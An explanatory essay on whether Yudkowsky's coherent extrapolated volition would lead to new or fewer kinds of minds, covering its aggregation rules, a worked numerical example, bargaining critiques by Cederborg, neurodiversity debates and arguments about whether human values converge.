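# Would coherent extrapolated volition lead to a future with kinds of minds that do not exist today?

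## What is being asked, and what is coherent extrapolated volition?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very powerful artificial intelligence should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that the machine should work out what human beings would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer, and act on the wishes they would then share. He opposed giving it a list of moral principles, because its builders would probably get some of them wrong, and having it simply do as people ask, because people often ask for things they would regret.

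A machine able to do that could also affect which kinds of people exist. It could help parents choose their children's traits, help adults alter their own brains, or create kinds of minds that evolution never produced. The question is whether CEV, applied to the people alive today, would lead to a future with more kinds of minds than exist now, or fewer. Nobody has built anything that could run the procedure, and every answer depends on it working roughly as Yudkowsky describes.

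### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea of volition with an example. Fred has two boxes in front of him, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Although Fred's decision is to take box A, in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for wanting in that sense. Someone who knew where the diamond was and gave Fred box A because he asked for it would not have helped him much.

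To say that Fred "would want" box B is to imagine a Fred who knows one more fact and ask what he would choose. This is a small extrapolation, of a kind people usually make without noticing. The entry on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed Yudkowsky's ideas, gives another everyday example, in which a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring lemonade. Similar ideas appeared earlier in academic philosophy. The entry names the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, which are based, roughly, on what a fully informed version of a person would advise.

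Other questions require much more extrapolation. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Fred would need years of education. He would have to answer moral questions that he cannot yet pose, and he might become someone the present Fred would not recognise. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result of an extrapolation to the person as he is now. Even so, the present Fred already has some relevant wishes. He would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he does not know what a paperclip is.

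The question of what kinds of minds ought to exist looks more like the question about code than the one about boxes. Most people have never given it much thought, so their offhand answers may be a poor guide to what they would conclude after thinking it through.

### The clauses of the formula

In Yudkowsky's formula, our volition is what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. The case of Fred and the diamond illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster covers conclusions that a person would reach with another week to consider the problem, and Yudkowsky also includes thinking better, with extra neurons if necessary.

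Extrapolating us as "more the people we wished we were" changes our character as well as our knowledge. Suppose Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. He says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of it. If the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This raises an awkward question for anyone whose way of thinking might also be changed.

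Yudkowsky includes the condition of growing up further together because people form their views in company. He wants the AI to model how we would argue with and influence one another, rather than predict what each of us would become alone.

The rest of the formula covers what the AI does with billions of separate results. It acts where the extrapolations converge and the wishes cohere, meaning that there is strong agreement and no strong disagreement to cancel it. The AI does not simply count how many people agree, and the rules that Yudkowsky sketches make it easier to stop something than to bring it about. Where the course of humanity depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI keeps the options open. The last two clauses apply people's wishes to the procedure itself. Those wishes determine which of their desires enter the calculation, so a man who would rather his envy did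 not count can have it left out. The procedure may also rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky wrote for, gives a later and plainer account in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. In this account, the AI does what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. Nearly everyone would then want not to be turned into paperclips. They might never agree on the best pizza topping, in which case the AI should leave toppings alone. Much of what follows depends on whether most people, extrapolated in this way, would agree about which kinds of minds should exist.

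The idealised people in CEV's calculation are distinct from the people in the future that results. The calculation includes a Fred with extra neurons and no hatred, who is arguably already a kind of mind that nobody has today, but he is only a model. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI could make such predictions without creating anyone, as one person can imagine another's reaction. Modelling this Fred does not settle whether he would want real minds like his own to exist or would prefer a world of ordinary Freds.

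### An ideal target, and a first step

Neither account offers CEV as something to build soon. Arbital presents it as the ideal thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence if its builders can trust themselves to align it on a very complicated goal. But it argues against trying this first, because the mission is open-ended, the goal involves recursion, and even a phrase like "know more" involves hidden value judgments that somebody would have to teach the machine. Arbital recommends giving the first such AI a limited task and suggests that CEV might serve as an agreed aim for the second.

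In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky also calls CEV an "initial dynamic". Its purpose is to find out what arrangement humanity wants, and the answer might be a constitution, a different kind of AI, or no AI at all. The first run might therefore decide very little directly about which kinds of minds will exist. It might set up a successor and leave that decision to the successor or to the people living under it.

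### Minority profiles and novel profiles

A cognitive profile is a lasting pattern in how a mind perceives, attends, feels and reasons. Most people have similar profiles. A minority profile is one that exists today but is rare, such as autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that often involves learning difficulties and marked sociability. A novel profile is one that nobody alive has, such as that of a person who could give full attention to ten conversations at once.

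The usual word for people with minority profiles is "neurodivergent", and for the majority "neurotypical". Zaneva, Coll-Martín and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated introductory reading list for neurodiversity*, credit the first term to the activist Kassiane Asasumasu, who defined it as neurologically divergent from typical. She meant it broadly enough to include epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and cluster headaches. Other writers use it only for developmental conditions such as autism, dyslexia and dyspraxia. The narrower use is closer to this report's subject, since a headache is not in itself a way of thinking.

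"Neurodiversity" is the older word, and its origin is disputed. For years most accounts credited Judy Singer, who wrote an honours thesis in 1998 about Independent Living, an email list for autistic people. *The neurodiversity concept was developed collectively* (Botha, Chapman and colleagues, 2024), a letter by six autistic scholars, traces the idea further back. Tony Langdon, a member of the list, wrote of the "neurological diversity of people" in 1996. The journalist Harvey Blume used "neurological diversity" in print in 1997 and "neurodiversity" in 1998, and attributed the ideas to autistic people online. Singer (2024), in *Revealed*, strongly rejects the correction and claims that she coined the word. Martijn Dekker, who founded the list and found Langdon's message in its archive, told The 19th (2024), an American news outlet, that Singer was the first to bring the idea into academia.

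Langdon's message is relevant to CEV because he argued in it that atypical people supply the different perspectives from which a society gets its new ideas. If he was right, someone who doesn't value autism for its own sake could still have a reason to want autistic people around.

The neurodiversity movement's larger claims are also disputed. In *Does the heterogeneity of autism undermine the neurodiversity paradigm?*, Hughes (2020) identifies three in the literature: that autism is not a disorder, that it enriches human diversity, and that it is neither unnatural nor abnormal. He takes the first to be central. Its defenders often argue by analogy with homosexuality: a disorder is harmful by definition, the only harm associated with autism comes from discrimination, and so autism is not a disorder. Hughes replies that autism varies too much for this argument to work, because some forms of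 it are harmful in ways that unjust treatment cannot wholly explain. He concludes that the argument cannot support the concept of neurodiversity or the movement's policies, but not that the concept is useless or the policies are mistaken. For CEV, the disagreement is partly factual, and people who knew more would presumably know how much of the harm would remain in a fairer society.

### Prevent, permit, protect, promote

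CEV could treat a profile in at least four ways, so "Would the future include such minds?" is not a yes-or-no question. It could prevent the profile from arising, permit it and leave the matter to individual choice, protect it by blocking its removal, or promote it by bringing it about. The table uses autism as the example of a minority profile and a mind that can follow ten conversations at once as the example of a novel one.

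| What CEV does | Autism | Following ten conversations at once |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Not for long. Parents have no more autistic children, and the profile ends with the last autistic person. | No. Nobody can become such a mind or create one. |
| Permit | As many as people choose. If parents can select against autism and nearly all do, it may all but vanish. | Only if somebody wants to be such a mind, or to have such a child, and has the means. |
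| Protect | Yes, at about the rate at which autism arises unaided, because parents cannot select against it. | Not from protection alone. There is nothing to protect until somebody makes the first one. |
| Promote | Yes, and perhaps in greater numbers than now, because CEV adds to the autistic births that would have happened anyway. | Yes, even if no individual would have taken the step alone. |

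The two columns differ because autism arises without anyone deciding that it should, whereas a novel profile of this kind probably needs someone to act. Protection is therefore enough to preserve autism but not to create a new profile. Permission is not entirely neutral, because its effect depends on whether parents have a means of selection. Leaving people alone preserves autism while parents have no such means, but once they do, it could end autism through millions of separate decisions, none of which aimed at that result.

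The four answers can also be combined. For example, CEV might protect living autistic people from anyone who would alter them against their will, and still permit parents to avoid having autistic children.

### Why the people consulted do not settle it

The extrapolation base is the set of individuals whose volitions the AI extrapolates. In CEV, these are the humans now alive. None of them has a novel profile, so it might seem that nobody would speak for novel minds and that no such minds would exist.

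That does not follow, because people have wishes about more than their own kind. Arbital leaves animals out of the base but still says a vegan need not fear the outcome for them, because a small group that strongly wants animals protected should prevail if hardly anyone else gains much from hurting them. A neurotypical father may want there to be autistic people in a thousand years because he has an autistic daughter and likes how she sees things. Someone may want there to be minds wiser than any human one without expecting to become one herself. A place in the base also doesn't guarantee that a kind of mind will continue. Autistic people are in it, but they are few, and some of them might on reflection prefer that autism did not continue.

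The base does fix whose wishes count at the start. LessWrong's entry gives the example of a pill that makes you want to kill people. After taking it you would approve of killing, but that would not make killing right, because the theory ties "right" to the mind you have now. By the same reasoning, if a new kind of mind would be glad to exist once made, that does not count in favor of making it unless people alive now care about that gladness. Adrià Moret and others would widen the base. Moret would include sentient non-humans and possibly future digital minds.

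### What people have already said about it

Direct discussion of the question is sparse, and Yudkowsky discouraged it. He thought that arguing about what CEV would output was fun, useless and a distraction from the technical work. On the SL4 mailing list, where much of the early discussion of CEV took place, he set the price of such argument at a $10 donation to his institute for 48 hours, or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

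His own essay nevertheless contains a passage that comes close, in which he explains why the AI should not just give each individual his or her own extrapolated wish. A six-month-old infant, he says, has no wish to become an adult human, and an AI that took the infant's volition literally might turn it into an "autistic super-infant". Neurodiversity advocates would surely contest this use of "autistic". Yudkowsky thinks that transforming the infant this way would be a terrible mistake, but he imagines that a thirty-second-century civilisation might see nothing wrong with it, because its own minds would be far stranger. He also imagines that humankind might settle on a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside that range to grow into it.

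The first guess comes close to permitting new kinds of minds, and the second to preventing them. Yudkowsky does not choose between the guesses, and says the extrapolated majority would correct him if he were wrong about infants. Going further requires examining how the procedure turns wishes into outcomes, whether different minds want different things after reflection, how idealisation affects an unusual way of thinking, and what reasons informed people would have to want variety or do without it.

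## How would the procedure turn wishes about minds into outcomes?

Yudkowsky's essay includes rules for turning billions of extrapolated wishes into a decision. He stated them in words, with hardly any numbers, and called some of the quantities ad hoc. The rules are still definite enough to apply to a case, and for rare or new kinds of minds the results differ considerably from those of a referendum.

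### Spread, muddle and distance

An AI that extrapolates people's wishes will be more certain of some than of others, and Yudkowsky does not want it to treat an uncertain guess as a firm one. He uses "spread" to mean unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things the AI cannot compute, your volition about bananas is spread out. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be for you to understand and accept the extrapolated wish. At short distance, you would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, you would need a long education, after which it would seem obvious. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

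Wishes about which minds should exist could easily have all these faults. A mother might want a cure for her son's autism but be horrified at having him replaced by a different boy. Her wish is muddled unless further thought would show her which of his traits she wants gone. Her view of an entirely new kind of mind may be spread out, because it depends on which one she happens to imagine first. If that mind has emotions nobody has now, her conclusions after centuries of thought may be at a great distance from anything she can follow today. However, the AI weighs wishes as they would be after more knowledge and thought, which would probably resolve some of her muddle. Only the muddle that remains counts against a wish.

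### Strength of agreement, and the bias towards "no"

Coherence rises as more people agree on a wish, and as their agreement rests on stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. Active disagreement lowers it, but by less if the disagreement is muddled. Yudkowsky says a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky uses "influence" for what the AI does to serve coherent wishes, and how much agreement it needs depends on the action. It needs much less agreement to rule out a narrow slice of the possible futures than to steer humanity into one. Spread, muddle and distance also weaken the case for making something happen more than they weaken the case for stopping it.

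Yudkowsky illustrates this with cheesecake. Suppose the AI finds an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same rule, a high chance that wiser people would prize autism counts against eliminating it, even if their reasons make no sense to us, but gives little reason to have more of it. The argument gives much less support to a new kind of mind, because there is not yet anything to protect from destruction. The same 80% chance might support keeping the means of creating such a mind available, but Yudkowsky wants the AI to be slow to take steps like creating one.

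### Leaving things open

Often people will have no coherent wish. Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep the options open in such cases rather than force a coherent wish. This is hard to do for minds, because parents who can select against a kind of mind may end it while the AI waits. Perhaps a superintelligence could bring it back, though restoring the biology seems more plausible than restoring a community with its own history and friendships. Creating a new kind of mind is also hard to reverse, since the new minds would have lives of their own and nobody could decently end them.

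Yudkowsky starts with a collective procedure rather than one that gives each person their own extrapolated wish, because he prefers reversible steps. The collective procedure could later hand power to individuals, but he sees no way back from the individual one. Applying the same caution, the AI would preserve existing profiles for the time being and introduce new ones slowly.

Some disagreements may not need settling. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) gives the example of two people who each want an apple, and who have no conflict if there are two apples. It suggests that AI systems with enough resources might let groups with different values live side by side. This could work for people who want to live among minds that follow ten conversations at once and people who would rather not. It would not satisfy someone who wants no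 such mind to exist anywhere, even if she had a planet of her own.

When the AI does act, Yudkowsky would like it to choose a few universal background rules that people could learn in reasonable time, rather than optimise every detail of their lives. These rules would work like laws of nature. One existing rule, which he detests, is that people age, weaken, slowly lose neurons and die. So a rule is not safe from change just because nature has always followed it. But the preference for a few simple rules does make some outcomes less likely. "Nobody may alter another person's mind without consent" is short enough to learn, while a schedule fixing how many people of each cognitive profile will be born is closer to the detailed control he wanted to avoid. If CEV promoted variety, it would more likely give people the means to create it than set quotas.

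### An example with 1,000 people

Nobody has measured these wishes, and the weights and thresholds here are illustrative. In this example, the AI has extrapolated the volitions of 1,000 people. A firm, clear wish counts for 1, a mild one counts for 0.2, and muddle halves a wish's weight. CEV prevents something if the weight against it exceeds the weight for it by at least 25, and promotes something if the weight for it exceeds the weight against it by at least 300. The higher threshold for promoting something represents the bias towards "no".

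Suppose that 600 people have a mild, muddled wish for a minority profile to be gone, 100 firmly want it kept, and the rest do not mind. Suppose also that 50 people firmly want a novel profile, 400 have a mild but unmuddled fear of it, and the rest do not mind.

| | Minority profile | Novel profile |
|---|---|---|
| Weight against | 600 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 60 | 400 × 0.2 = 80 |
| Weight in favour | 100 × 1 = 100 | 50 × 1 = 50 |
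| Margin | 40 in favour | 30 against |
| Does CEV prevent it? (needs 25 against) | No | Yes |
| Does CEV promote it? (needs 300 in favour) | No | No |

The minority profile would lose a referendum by six to one, but it survives under this procedure by a fairly comfortable margin. If the 600 opponents were not muddled at all, their weight would be 120, still 5 short of what they need to prevent it. With the muddle left in, the number of supporters could fall from 100 to 36 without a ban, but a fall to 35 would bring one about.

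The ban on the novel profile is much easier to overturn. Six more firm supporters would be enough, and so would muddle in the fear, which would cut the weight against the profile to 40. But for CEV to promote the profile, it would need 330 more firm supporters.

Protecting a profile means preventing its removal. If people took the same sides on protection, the margin of 40 would pass the lower threshold and CEV would protect the minority profile. But they might not, because someone who is glad that autistic people exist may still object to a rule that limits what parents can choose, and parents who want that freedom may want it firmly.

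The result also depends on how the AI divides up the questions. Suppose it asks a single question, whether to ban both profiles, and adds everyone's weights. The margins of 40 in favour of allowing one profile and 30 against allowing the other add up to 10 in favour, so CEV bans neither. Yudkowsky gives some reason to expect wishes for tolerance to combine. He says that the hatred between Israelis and Palestinians cancels out, but that Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes add up. Similarly, support for the two profiles adds up if their advocates want every kind of mind left alone, but doesn't if each group cares only about its own profile.

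### What counts as a narrow slice of the future?

The example assumes that CEV can ban either profile at the low threshold. This holds only if the ban rules out a narrow range of possible futures, which is doubtful for a minority profile.

Yudkowsky's rule concerns slices of the possible futures. Autistic people are a small part of the population, but nearly every future with ordinary human births will include some of them unless somebody intervenes. To remove autism for good, CEV would have to steer humanity into the smaller range of futures where it never recurs. That would need a margin of something like 300, and the opponents in the example cannot come close. Even if all 1,000 people mildly wanted autism gone, with no muddle, their wishes would add up to only 200.

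Perhaps the AI should instead classify the ban as a small "no", since it prohibits only one thing and a future without autism could still vary in countless other ways. Yudkowsky does not say how to measure the width of a slice of possible futures, and any measure involves a judgment about which differences between futures matter. The baseline can also shift. Once nearly all parents can select against autism and do so, futures with autistic people become the unusual ones, and keeping the autistic profile starts to look like steering.

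How much agreement CEV would need to ban a novel profile depends on how narrowly the profile is described. "Minds that can follow ten conversations at once" covers a fairly narrow slice of possible futures, so CEV could rule it out on slight agreement. "Any mind outside today's range" is much broader. If people can redesign themselves for thousands of years, most of the futures open to them may contain some such mind, and forbidding them all would permanently confine humanity to a narrow slice. A margin of 30 should not be enough for that. However, CEV could ban each novel profile on slight agreement as it was proposed, until it had in effect imposed the general ban without the agreement that ban requires. To apply the rule sensibly, the AI would have to consider the bans together.

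Counting possible futures fits Yudkowsky's wording better than counting people. Under that count, it is hard to remove minority kinds of mind as long as they still arise without intervention, and hard to ban new kinds in general, but still easy to block particular new designs.

### Rules that the procedure may rewrite

Within two days of writing these rules about coherence and influence, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a good system for humanity to live under, which he calls a "Nice Place to Live". The rules now seemed to him to belong to the second. He would keep them in the initial procedure only if they did not fill it with "inertial mud". He worried that if every change requires compromise, people may never be able to adopt something better than compromise. The procedure might therefore have to be entirely rewritable when the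 win is strong enough.

In the example, the thresholds of 25 and 300 might therefore apply for only one round. It is hard to guess how a rewrite would change them. Most people are in a minority about something and may want to keep strong vetoes to protect themselves. But they may also want to relax the bias towards "no" for reasons unrelated to minds, such as ending ageing sooner, and that would also make it easier to promote new profiles. If they also weakened the veto of small, firm groups, the 100 defenders of the minority profile could lose to opponents who never cared much about it.

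Yudkowsky admits a real possibility that, if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the rest. He guesses that the successor to the first procedure would include a Bill of Rights, but he refuses to write one himself because he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. The procedure would therefore have to produce any right of existing kinds of people to continue, or of adults to change their own brains. The main safeguard he considers is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can stop the AI from going ahead but cannot edit the result.

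He also guesses that people would want the first round to be modest. It would give civilisation emergency first aid, using measures acceptable across the range of things people might turn out to want, and people would vote directly once they had become wise enough. If he is right, the people who decided about new minds would have changed a good deal by then.

### Bargaining instead of adding

To add up strengths of wish, the AI needs a common scale for them, and it is not obvious where one would come from. In the later account at Arbital, Yudkowsky turns to bargaining. He borrows a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed in *Moral uncertainty* for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote. The option with the most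 votes always wins, but the delegates act as if the vote were a lottery in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so a bloc with 51% of the delegates cannot ignore everyone else. If the person gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism, the parliament might have him live mostly selfishly but donate some of his income to research on existential risks, which matters greatly to the utilitarian delegates.

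*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a version with a real lottery and explains which faults it might avoid. If you choose the option most likely to be permissible, you ignore how much is at stake. If you multiply probabilities by stakes, you can end up following a theory you barely believe, such as one on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. The 2004 rules have a similar problem, since one person with a strong enough wish could outweigh everybody else. The example avoided this by capping the weight of each wish at 1, which is itself a value judgment.

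When the delegates represent people, a committed minority does well. The 100 people who want to keep the minority profile have a tenth of the votes, and their delegates will give up a great deal on other questions to protect it. The 600 opponents hardly care and can drop the matter in return for something they want more. The 50 supporters of the novel profile may gain even more from bargaining. They could offer the 400 fearful people safeguards or votes on other questions, and because the fear is mild, those people should not need much in return. So a profile that CEV prevents under the 2004 rules might well go ahead under these rules.

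Bargaining also gives power to people who want to hurt others. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want everybody else to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for this unless they get a deal. Everyone else's delegates must act as if any vote could win, so they will accept almost anything to prevent that outcome, including a lesser but still horrific punishment.

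Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on the Arbital page. Suppose that 1% of people want to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Without a deal, the others face a 1% chance of −100 and a 99% chance of +1, which averages −0.01. Getting nothing would be slightly better, so the 1% can demand the entire future. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start the bargaining from that lottery. With that starting point, people who merely want a certain kind of mind not to exist would have less bargaining power than people who want such minds to suffer.

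A commenter on Cederborg's post doubted that the problem would matter in practice. He guessed that nobody's extrapolated volition is fanatical, because people who advocate eternal torture are confused and would not endorse it on reflection. He added that fanatics are rare, and that minds redesigned for welfare would probably be about as capable of happiness as of suffering, which would make the threat of suffering less powerful. Cederborg replied that the advantage always goes to whoever in the group is most determined to hurt others. He seems right that the rarity of fanatics is little comfort. If only 0.1% of people are fanatics but their Hell is 1,000 times as bad as Heaven is good, the average again comes out just below zero. The commenter's point about reflection is stronger, but nobody knows how much cruelty would survive reflection.

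If the designers drop the lottery, the procedure reverts to majority rule. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) describes a bloc of 51% who agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49%. With no risk of losing, the 51% would get their way even though they barely care. In the 1,000-person example, the 600 mild opponents of the minority profile would win.

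Cederborg also considers adding up people's wishes after rescaling them, so that each person's ratings of the possible outcomes vary by the same amount. This favours anyone with a single obsession. Suppose there are a trillion possible outcomes, and Bob rates one of them 1 and all the others 0. Because his ratings hardly vary, the AI has to stretch them until his favourite is about a million standard deviations above the rest. For someone who rates half the outcomes 1 and half 0, the gap between the two halves is only two standard deviations. Bob can therefore outweigh nearly 500,000 such people, and if his favourite outcome is a world with exactly one kind of mind, he could end cognitive variety by himself.

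Cederborg suggests that the AI should count a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person approves of counting it. This rule would protect living autistic people from anyone who wished them harm, but it would do less to ensure that there are autistic people in the future. A wish that no more autistic children be born is not clearly about any living person, and many who hold it would say they are concerned for the children's well-being, which the rule allows. People with novel profiles do not exist yet, so they cannot withhold approval.

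In another case on the Arbital page, 90% of extrapolated humanity would like to own artificial people as slaves, and would gain so much from it that a strongly opposed minority could not stop them even by bargaining. CEV might then create great numbers of new kinds of minds as slaves. As a check, Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating the project's contributors separately and letting them accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI runs the procedure again without the parts of anyone's volition that would disregard other people's welfare if they had the power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This check protects the artificial people only if the extrapolated contributors care about them more than the majority does.

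## Do people whose minds work differently want different things after reflection?

The example with 1,000 people took their wishes as given. Real people's wishes would depend partly on whether those with different cognitive profiles still wanted different things after learning more and thinking for longer. If they didn't, neurotypical people's wishes could represent those of autistic people, and a profile could disappear without any distinctive values being lost. If they did, people with each profile would have their own stake in the outcome, and the number of them would matter.

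Even if everybody agreed on values after reflection, the future could still have many kinds of minds, because they might all conclude that such a world is better. People might also agree to leave each other alone while agreeing on little else.

### The argument from shared biology

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, gives a biological reason to expect people to be alike. A complex adaptation, such as an eye, needs many genes working together, and evolution builds it out of genes that nearly everyone already has. Suppose gene B helps only animals that also have gene A. While A is rare, B rarely helps, so natural selection does little to spread it. Once nearly every animal has A, B becomes useful and spreads too, and then a gene C that depends on both can spread.

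Yudkowsky concludes that all members of a sexually reproducing species share their complex machinery, because an adaptation that depended on several uncommon genes would almost never come together in one animal. If an adaptation needs six genes, and each occurs independently in 10% of the population, the chance that one animal has all six is one in a million. Even that animal would usually pass on only some of them to its young. One bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings, and Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as the village idiot. Yudkowsky allows one exception, the difference between the sexes, because neither sex can drive the other to extinction.

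He took the argument from evolutionary psychology. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) tried to reconcile a universal human nature with each person's genetic uniqueness. They argue that inherited differences between people are mostly quantitative differences in mechanisms that everyone has. They think most of these differences serve no useful function in personality. Some are noise from mutations. Others may be side effects of evolving resistance to parasites. Parasites create selection for people whose biochemistry differs from their neighbours', and those biochemical differences may incidentally alter temperament.

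On this view, an autistic person and a neurotypical one have the same basic equipment for fear, affection, planning and grief. That fits what some autistic people report. In one forum discussion of Yudkowsky's ideas, an autistic contributor described growing up among people who mistook unusual outward signs for not caring, even about things the contributor cared about deeply. The contributor thought that autistic and other people feel the same emotions but show them differently, and sometimes feel them in response to different things. If so, part of the apparent difference in values is a mistake by observers, which an AI that knew both people well would not make.

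### The same parts with different settings

People whose minds work the same way can still reach different conclusions. Suppose Anna and Ben both care about honesty and about sparing people pain, and must decide whether to tell a dying man something that will hurt him. Telling him scores 10 for honesty and 0 for sparing pain, while silence scores 0 for honesty and 10 for sparing pain. Anna gives honesty a weight of 0.6 and sparing pain a weight of 0.4, so she favours telling him by 6 to 4. Ben's weights are reversed, so he favours silence by 6 to 4. They disagree even though neither lacks anything the other has. More knowledge would help them agree if one of them had misjudged how much the truth would hurt, but it's not obvious that it would change their weights.

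Tooby and Cosmides argue that no human has an elaborate faculty that others lack, but they allow for differences of degree. Their argument cannot rule out a disagreement like this one, because it doesn't limit how far apart two people can end up when one of them feels other people's distress much more strongly, or finds unpredictability much harder to bear.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised further doubts. One pointed out that selection can preserve several versions of a gene indefinitely if each is an advantage while it is rare, as with some genes for resisting disease. Another suspected that personality types persist this way, each doing well because most people are of another type. The same reader mentioned face blindness, which may affect about 2% of people and went largely unnoticed because those who have it learn to work around it. Other traits thought to be universal may also have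 exceptions that nobody has looked for.

Yudkowsky notes that a single mutation can knock out a complex mechanism. A mind can therefore be unusual because it lacks something, even if no new mechanism has evolved. For example, Williams syndrome results from the deletion of a small group of genes and can greatly change how sociable someone is.

One reader guessed that the post was leading up to a claim that all humans share a more or less objective morality. The reader objected that what everyone has in common can't settle an argument between two humans, because no human could hold a moral view that was really contrary to human nature. Yudkowsky replied that the post was not meant to lead to that claim. He also told another reader that the principle does not apply to things people design, since a designer can change many parts at once. An engineered mind could therefore have a wholly new faculty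 of a kind that evolution almost never gives to a single person, and we couldn't rely on biology to ensure that it shared our values.

### The psychopath's pill

Yudkowsky thinks the wide differences in people's moral opinions today are weak evidence about where they would end up after reflection, because people can be wrong about their own values. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), he imagines Bob, who believes that abortion is wrong. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of. He may be confused about consciousness, and so define a person in a way that he would later give up. Or his Christian upbringing may still influence his judgment although he no longer thinks it should. In any of these cases, Bob's own values might permit abortion even though he sincerely says they forbid it.

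Yudkowsky extends the thought to psychopaths, who have little or no concern for other people. He says a psychopath still shares a moral frame of reference with the rest of us if, when fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others. Yudkowsky would take such a pill himself if he learned that his ability to care was damaged. He concedes that some fully informed psychopaths might refuse. But he thinks people should be very slow to decide that they have nothing to argue about with another human being, and should reserve that conclusion for things like a machine that wants only paperclips.

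Several readers asked about the opposite pill, which would turn a person into a psychopath. One asked which frame of reference a person belongs to if he would choose to take it. Another guessed that many people would take it if the social consequences were small. A third, whose highest goal was his own happiness, found the offer hard to answer. He eventually decided that the happy sociopath he became would be someone else, and he wasn't sure he cared whether that person was happy.

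These replies reveal a gap in the test. Someone's willingness to change shows that he shares another person's values only if those values motivate it. A psychopath who took the pill to stay out of prison would be acting out of prudence, which he already had. And if some caring people would take the opposite pill, we can't use the test to determine which group has the defect.

In reply, one reader asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay person that, if fully informed, they would take a pill to change their orientation, and accused him of treating ordinary human differences as faults. Autism raises the same difficulty. An autistic woman who refuses a pill that would make her neurotypical may care about other people as much as anyone does, but prefer her own way of noticing and thinking. Her refusal is evidence that she values that way of thinking, but not that she disagrees with neurotypical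 people about how to treat others. CEV could count her as agreeing with them for most purposes. But she might disagree with many of them about whether autism should continue, and that disagreement might persist however much they all learned, unless the idealisation changed how her mind works as well as what she believes.

### Small differences and a powerful optimiser

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, uses some of Yudkowsky's arguments to challenge the hope that people's values would converge after reflection. Yudkowsky has long warned that human value is fragile. For example, an AI with all our values except our dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever, and he would regard that future as worthless. Carlsmith says some of his friends would be content with such a future, or with a pleasant simulation cut off from reality. If they would still want this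 after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they are not much better than an AI that only wants to make paperclips.

The reasoning is that two sets of values can lead to the same decision in nearly every choice people face today and still rank different futures highest. An ordinary person picks from a short list of options, and both sets usually favour the same one. A very powerful AI searches an enormous range and picks the most extreme option, and at that extreme the two sets may favour completely different things. Carlsmith illustrates this with an analogy from the writer Scott Alexander. On the San Francisco Bay Area's railway, it makes no difference which line you take from Balboa Park to West Oakland. If you stay on the train, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

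His best example is the disagreement between classical and negative utilitarians. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, so given unlimited power they would fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering, so they would prefer an empty universe. Yet people in the two camps often have similar styles of thinking, and even belong to the same blogging communities.

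This case also suggests that cognitive profile may not be the main source of disagreement. If people with such similar minds can end up disagreeing so much, two autistic people might disagree more with each other than either does with a neurotypical neighbour. A future could keep every existing profile and still lose many of today's values, and people who all shared one profile could still have bitter moral disputes.

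Carlsmith describes the claim that most people would converge as a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He argues that someone who expects convergence needs evidence for it, and that similar bodies, genes and upbringings may not be enough. He does not conclude that other people are as dangerous as a paperclip machine, and he thinks a great many of them would do far better with the future.

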